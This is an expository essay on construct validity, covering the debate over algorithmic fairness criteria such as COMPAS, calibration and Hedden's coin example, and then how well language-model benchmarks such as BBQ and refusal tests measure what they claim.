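Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as *essentially contested*, a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956 for concepts such as democracy and art. People use these words as praise, but what they are praising has several parts, which they weigh differently. The disputes continue because each side has respectable arguments and none is decisive. Fairness seems to fit this description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, even the old rule of treating like cases alike can support either side in the COMPAS dispute. Like cases could be people with the same score, who should then reoffend at the same rate,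 or people who behave alike afterwards, who should have had the same scores.

Jacobs and Wallach interpret an earlier dispute in the same way. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues contrasted *individual fairness*, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment, with *group fairness*, which requires that groups receive similar treatment. A firm could interview men and women at equal rates by choosing the best tenth of its male applicants and a random tenth of its female applicants, but it would pass over many well-qualified women for weaker candidates. Jacobs and Wallach say that a measure of group fairness will always lack content validity as a measure of individual fairness, because it leaves out what happens to each person.

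Individual fairness has the same kind of problem, since people disagree about what makes two applicants similar. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best available measure of similarity "as agreed upon by society". Jacobs and Wallach object that this phrase hides most of the difficulty.

Some computer scientists trace the conflict to assumptions about data instead. One assumption is that the records show people roughly as they are. Another is that the groups are alike underneath and the differences come from how officials collect the records. Anyone who makes the second assumption about reoffending can set the impossibility proof aside, because the groups' true rates are then equal.

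The choice of assumption can change whether a score counts as fair. Suppose that in the example above police catch every reoffender in the first group but only 80% of those in the second. The second group then has 500 reoffenders, the same as the first. If the score flagged uncaught reoffenders as often as caught ones, 300 of its 400 flags in the second group were correct, or 75%, compared with 60% in the first group. The false positive rate is 20% in the second group and 40% in the first. The score had predictive parity on the arrest records, but when uncaught reoffenders are counted it has neither predictive parity nor equal false positive rates.

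Evidence about policing could therefore settle part of the argument. But a disagreement about data can't explain the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, because both measured reoffending by re-arrest. The apparently factual assumption that groups are alike can also be a value judgment. Someone might accept that two groups differ and still hold that a decision should ignore differences people had no control over.

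#### Belief and action

Hellman thinks the two criteria should not be called different conceptions of fairness. In her view, predictive parity is about what to believe, whereas fairness is usually about what to do, and the right action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one of her examples, a family finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but treats her anyway, because the disease is fatal without early treatment. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case and acquit him in a criminal one.

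Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positive to false negative rates. If a score produces relatively more false alarms for Black defendants and relatively more missed reoffenders for White defendants, the two groups seem to face different standards of proof. She treats this as a reason to check the data rather than as proof of unfairness, because the ratio also shifts when one group contains more high-risk people. It is also a reason to ask whether the score compounds an earlier injustice, for example by counting a short education against people who left school early because their schools were bad.

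Hellman's jury example suggests that predictive parity matters for action too. She says it would plainly be discrimination to convict Black defendants on weaker evidence than White defendants. Suppose a judge detains everyone with a high-risk flag, and the flag is correct for 60% of flagged White defendants but only 50% of flagged Black defendants. The judge is detaining Black defendants on weaker evidence because the flag lacks predictive parity. Hellman also calls fairness a contested concept and expects well-reasoned arguments for different conceptions of it, so her view is closer to Jacobs and Wallach's than her criticism suggests.

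#### Coins and rooms

A more radical objection is that most of these criteria aren't requirements of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues this about equal false positive rates, and points out that people who describe a trade-off assume both sides matter. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven criteria and rejects ten.

Hedden imagines people who each receive a coin at random and then go at random into one of two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if that chance is above one half. Room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. Room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as the labels imply, each room gets ten heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, the false negative rates are 10%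 and 40%, and predictions of heads are correct 75% and 60% of the time.

Nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, and no other method would predict better. Hedden concludes that a fair algorithm can violate both error-rate balance and predictive parity, even when the two groups have the same underlying rate. The only criterion left is *calibration within groups*, which requires that in every group, 60% of the people who receive a score of 0.6 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. It is closely related to Northpointe's criterion. Hedden adds that violating the other criteria may still be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision.

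Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that each label in Hedden's example describes that person's own coin, while COMPAS scores a defendant by what similar people did. They think this may wrong the defendant, who has some claim to be treated as an individual, and that fairness may then require more than calibration. The difference is real, but it may not be enough to defend the criteria Hedden rejects. He also describes a version in which a well-calibrated algorithm predicts something like reoffending from any set of features, and people then go into rooms at random. The same criteria can be violated there, even though nobody is worse off because of their room.

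The better reply to the coin case is that race, unlike a room, has a history. Hedden grants that race has been a basis of oppression and that it affects both how people behave and which features they have. Someone who thinks fairness partly means not adding to the burdens of a group that already carries more than its share will find the coin case irrelevant. Hedden can set this view aside because he defines unfairness more narrowly, as unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. Jacobs and Wallach could fairly respond that this definition is itself one of the contested understandings of fairness.

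The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hu that a score calibrated for Black and White people, or for men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other groups those people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. If so, even a calibrated score doesn't mean the same thing for everyone.

#### Fairness beyond the algorithm

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that fairness is a property of algorithms. He asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, often with little chance to challenge the score. He cites a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents dreaded jail so much that Stevenson and Mayson concluded that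 no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

A score's effects also depend on who uses it. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more racially biased than the judges' discretion. Judges in mostly White rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Comparing the score's error rates would not have revealed this difference.

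Jacobs and Wallach can accept most of Narayanan's argument. They also object that the usual criteria consider only the system itself and leave out justice, and their test of consequences would cover the Kentucky judges. Narayanan still thinks fairness statistics are useful as diagnostics that might reveal discrimination in the wider system. Studying that system also requires measurement, since somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit to a defendant.

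Jacobs and Wallach want people to say which understanding of fairness they hold before they measure it. Narayanan's harder challenge is to this order. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and only discover their priorities by choosing between actual policies. A court might have to see how many people it would jail at each cut-off, and how many crimes that would prevent, before it could say what it meant by fairness. Jacobs and Wallach object to hiding that choice from the people it affects, but they don't describe a process for making it.

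## Benchmarks for language models: the framework applied to AI evaluation

Developers compare language models mainly by *benchmarks*, which pair a dataset with a scoring rule. Most are meant to measure constructs such as reasoning, bias or harmlessness, so the questions Jacobs and Wallach asked about income and arrests apply to benchmarks too.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), which Wallach co-authored, examined four benchmarks as measurement models of stereotyping. Two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give a language model sentences that differ mainly in whether they express a stereotype, and count how often the model assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability. Crowdworkers helped build both benchmarks from broad definitions, so they had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype. If one worker wrote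 a pair about men being taller than women and another rejected all such pairs, the final score would mix two constructs.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) more broadly criticized GLUE and ImageNet, which researchers had come to treat as measures of general progress in language and vision. They argued that every dataset is finite and specific, so no score on one can support a claim about general ability.

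### An explicit definition between the construct and the numbers

Jacobs and Wallach returned to the subject with 18 co-authors in *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025). They cite the 2021 paper for their validity tests but put the tests into a four-level scheme adapted from Adcock and Collier, and they use "concept" instead of "construct". Their main example is an attempt to measure how much text a language model produces that demeans social groups.

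| Level | In the example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group |
| Systematized concept | Counts of listed patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, for women, people over 40 and people with disabilities |
| Measurement instruments | Annotators, their written guidelines and a procedure for adding up the counts |
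| Measurements | The number that each piece of output receives |

If n₁ to nₖ are the counts of the k patterns in one output, then

score = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ

An output that compares people over 40 to animals twice and to worn-out machinery once scores 3. One that calls a wheelchair user "inspirational" for going to work scores 0, though people with disabilities might well object to it. More careful annotators wouldn't help, because the definition doesn't list this pattern. If it did and annotators kept missing it, the definition would be fine and the problem would be in the instrument.

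The 2021 paper went straight from the construct to its operationalization, which made these two faults hard to tell apart. Jacobs and Wallach did ask a system's makers to say which understanding of a contested construct they had adopted, but the framework had no separate step for that statement. Adding an explicit definition between the construct and its operationalization makes some of the validity tests more informative. Suppose the annotators' counts disagree with those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns. Both use the same definition, so the problem must be in the instruments. If the counts disagree with a measure built on another definition of demeaning text, the problem could be in the definition or the instruments.

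The new level also helps with the problem of who chooses a definition, since people from the affected groups can argue about a list of patterns without reading any code. Wallach and colleagues don't say how to settle disagreements. They also work through the example only on paper, so it isn't evidence that evaluations built this way turn out better.

Definitions also matter for capabilities such as mathematical reasoning. The MATH paper describes its benchmark in terms of problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other without either score being wrong.

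### What benchmark papers report about validity

Much of the recent work on construct validity in AI draws on the older psychometric literature rather than on Jacobs and Wallach. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) takes its breakdown of validity from psychometrics and asks evaluators to decide first whether their claim is about a construct or a *criterion*, something they can observe. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) base their account of validity on Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, and Campbell and Fiske. Their review is the largest survey of current practice covered here.

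The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

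In 12.3% of cases, benchmark makers chose questions only because they were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. This can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME mathematics exam, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers.

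*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which builds on both Wallach and Bean, concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity evidence. That goes too far, because a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, generally valid for measuring grade-school maths, but they doubt its validity as a measure of logical reasoning. Similarly, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that reported differences between models aren't all noise just because statistical tests are scarce.

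The review's measurements are only moderately reliable. Two experts coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers could easily differ on whether a definition is "contested", so that percentage is approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

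A benchmark's scores can be meaningful even if its documentation is poor, and good documentation doesn't guarantee meaningful scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines the scores. Jacobs and Wallach co-wrote the paper, and it cites the 2025 framework, but it adapts its method from Campbell and Fiske.

The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median and four on which formatting problems distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

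For each pair of benchmarks, they ranked the models on both and calculated the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks rank four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ is 0.8. If a bias benchmark ranks the same models 3, 4, 1, 2, its correlations with the reasoning benchmarks are −0.6 and −0.8. Desai and colleagues averaged such correlations within each label and between labels. If the labels are meaningful, benchmarks should correlate more strongly with others that share their label than with those that don't.

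Many correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label (refusal, safety detection or bias) were near zero or negative, so a model that did well on one bias benchmark might do badly on another. Capability benchmarks did correlate with one another, but reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks.

#### One ability or two?

Rankings throw away a lot of information, so the team also looked at individual answers. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which each language model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and

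probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The table gives the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities.

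| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Two refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helps less than separating two reasoning benchmarks from each other, so the scores give little reason to think that "reasoning" and "knowledge" refer to different abilities.

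Reasoning and knowledge may still be different. The open models in the sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to be better at almost everything. In the same way, shoe size and vocabulary would rank children aged 4 to 14 in a similar order because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues didn't remove this general factor in model performance, and they suggest that later work should.

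Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest case of two labels that do separate. A refusal benchmark tests whether a model turns down harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark tests whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal. The 0.062 may overstate the separation, because a single-ability statistical model can't represent scores that move in opposite directions and would fit badly even if one trait, such as general caution, drove both. People still need both benchmarks, since a language model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score.

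#### The effect of score format

Campbell and Fiske warned in 1959 that two tests can agree because they share a method. The bias benchmarks seem to have this problem. A model's ranking for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its ranking for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its ranking for gender bias on another.

Desai and colleagues then tested whether a shared construct or a shared format better predicted how strongly any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlated. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by another language model. Format had a coefficient of 0.275 and construct 0.138. When the team reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and construct no longer predicted the correlation.

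I would put less weight on that last result if most of the benchmarks graded by a language model are refusal benchmarks, because the effects of format and construct would then be hard to separate. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark helps separate the two, since its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of refusal benchmarks with free answers.

#### Does BBQ measure bias?

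BBQ is a set of questions about social situations, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is "Who is strong?" The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct. A model might choose John because it stereotypes men as strong or because it reasons badly.

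To find out which construct BBQ accuracy follows, Desai and colleagues calculated

average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

The difference was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks bias.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions like the one about the gym. The first correctly identifies 95 as unanswerable and gives the stereotyped answer to the other five. The second gets 60 right and splits its errors evenly, with 20 stereotyped answers and 20 that are not. The first model is much more accurate and gives users fewer stereotyped answers, but all of its errors follow the stereotype, while the second model's errors show no preference. Accuracy therefore ranks the models correctly if "bias" means how many stereotyped answers people see, but backwards if it means a tendency to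 favour stereotypes when unsure. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but companies report it less often.

The team found a similar result for DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks a model to predict from details such as race, gender and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its scoring rule penalises gaps between groups, so a model that knows more about real inequality may look more biased. The benchmark tracked knowledge more closely than bias, by 0.14. This is weaker evidence than the BBQ result, because the team chose the hypothesis after seeing the correlation in the same data, whereas earlier research had suggested the hypothesis about BBQ.

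#### How far the correlations can be trusted

Researchers have validated few if any AI benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues compared each benchmark with others that might also be faulty. If most bias benchmarks were bad, a good one would look like an outlier.

A safety construct may also have several dimensions. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up five signs that needn't correlate with one another, and doctors don't consider it invalid for that reason. Weak agreement among bias benchmarks could likewise mean that bias has several dimensions. Without an explicit definition of bias, it's hard to know whether two benchmarks give conflicting results about the same kind of bias or measure different kinds.

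The main patterns held among models released before October 2024 and among those released later. A check against an older set of published rankings is less reassuring because only three models appeared in both datasets. The correlation averaged 0.74 across ten benchmarks, but two rankings of three models can agree well by chance.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most complaints about benchmarks but thinks critics overlook why benchmarks have been useful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable. He makes his argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the institute's website, and in a 2026 book of the same name.

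Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models usually rank in the same order on different datasets, although their accuracy doesn't carry over, even between similar datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, keeping it similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as they could. When they trained the leading ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

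Random label errors matter less when a benchmark is used only to rank models. Suppose 10% of the answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are flipped at random. A model with a true accuracy of a will then score 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%, so both scores are wrong but the ranking is unchanged. For similar reasons, Hardt's department argues in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when annotators are unreliable, one noisy label per question is the best choice for benchmarking. That would not satisfy an auditor like Blodgett, who wants to know what each item measures. The argument also depends on the errors being random. BBQ accuracy systematically rewards good reasoning, so more questions of the same kind would only give a more precise ranking of models by reasoning ability.

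Hardt acknowledges that language models have made rankings less stable. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, so one model may have seen far more material like the test than another. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order of the top models, much as a weak candidate can change the order of the leaders in an election. To correct for unequal exposure to test-like material, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same training before each test. They tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and report much more consistent rankings across tasks on their leaderboard, LM-Harmony.

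Zhang and colleagues count it as a success when benchmarks for different tasks rank models in the same order, but Desai and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the benchmarks may not measure different constructs. A set of benchmarks that all gave the same ranking would be ideal for Hardt's purpose but would completely fail Desai and colleagues' test of discrimination.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* sensibly distinguishes whether a benchmark's ordering of models, its level or its construct holds up. A firm choosing a model to train further on its own data mostly needs the ordering. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs to know what the score measures and what level is acceptable, and Hardt himself says absolute scores don't transfer. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) make the compatible point in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score by itself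 describes performance on one dataset and one learning problem, and any wider claim needs further assumptions.

Hardt's remedy also seems a poor fit for safety. If every model practises refusing harmful requests before a refusal test, the test measures how well each can learn to refuse, but users get the model as its developer released it. I think Desai and colleagues have the stronger argument on safety, where benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. Hardt's position is stronger for general capability, because someone who just wants the better model may not care whether a benchmark measures reasoning or knowledge.

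### Uptake in tools, teaching and official work

The user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for assessing fairness, draws on the 2021 paper to explain construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a literature review conducted under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists construct-validity failures among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. The review is research rather than guidance, and it doesn't oblige anyone to validate a benchmark before relying on it.

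Truong and Koyejo, two of Desai's co-authors, begin their textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026) with a chapter on validity. They treat a construct as a hidden variable that causes a model's answers, which is closer to Borsboom's thermometer than to Jacobs and Wallach's view of socioeconomic status. In their conclusion, they admit that this leaves a large gap, because psychologists spent decades developing theories of verbal reasoning and mathematical ability in people, but researchers still disagree about what "reasoning" means for an AI system. Until researchers have a clear definition, they write, "validity analysis has no target".
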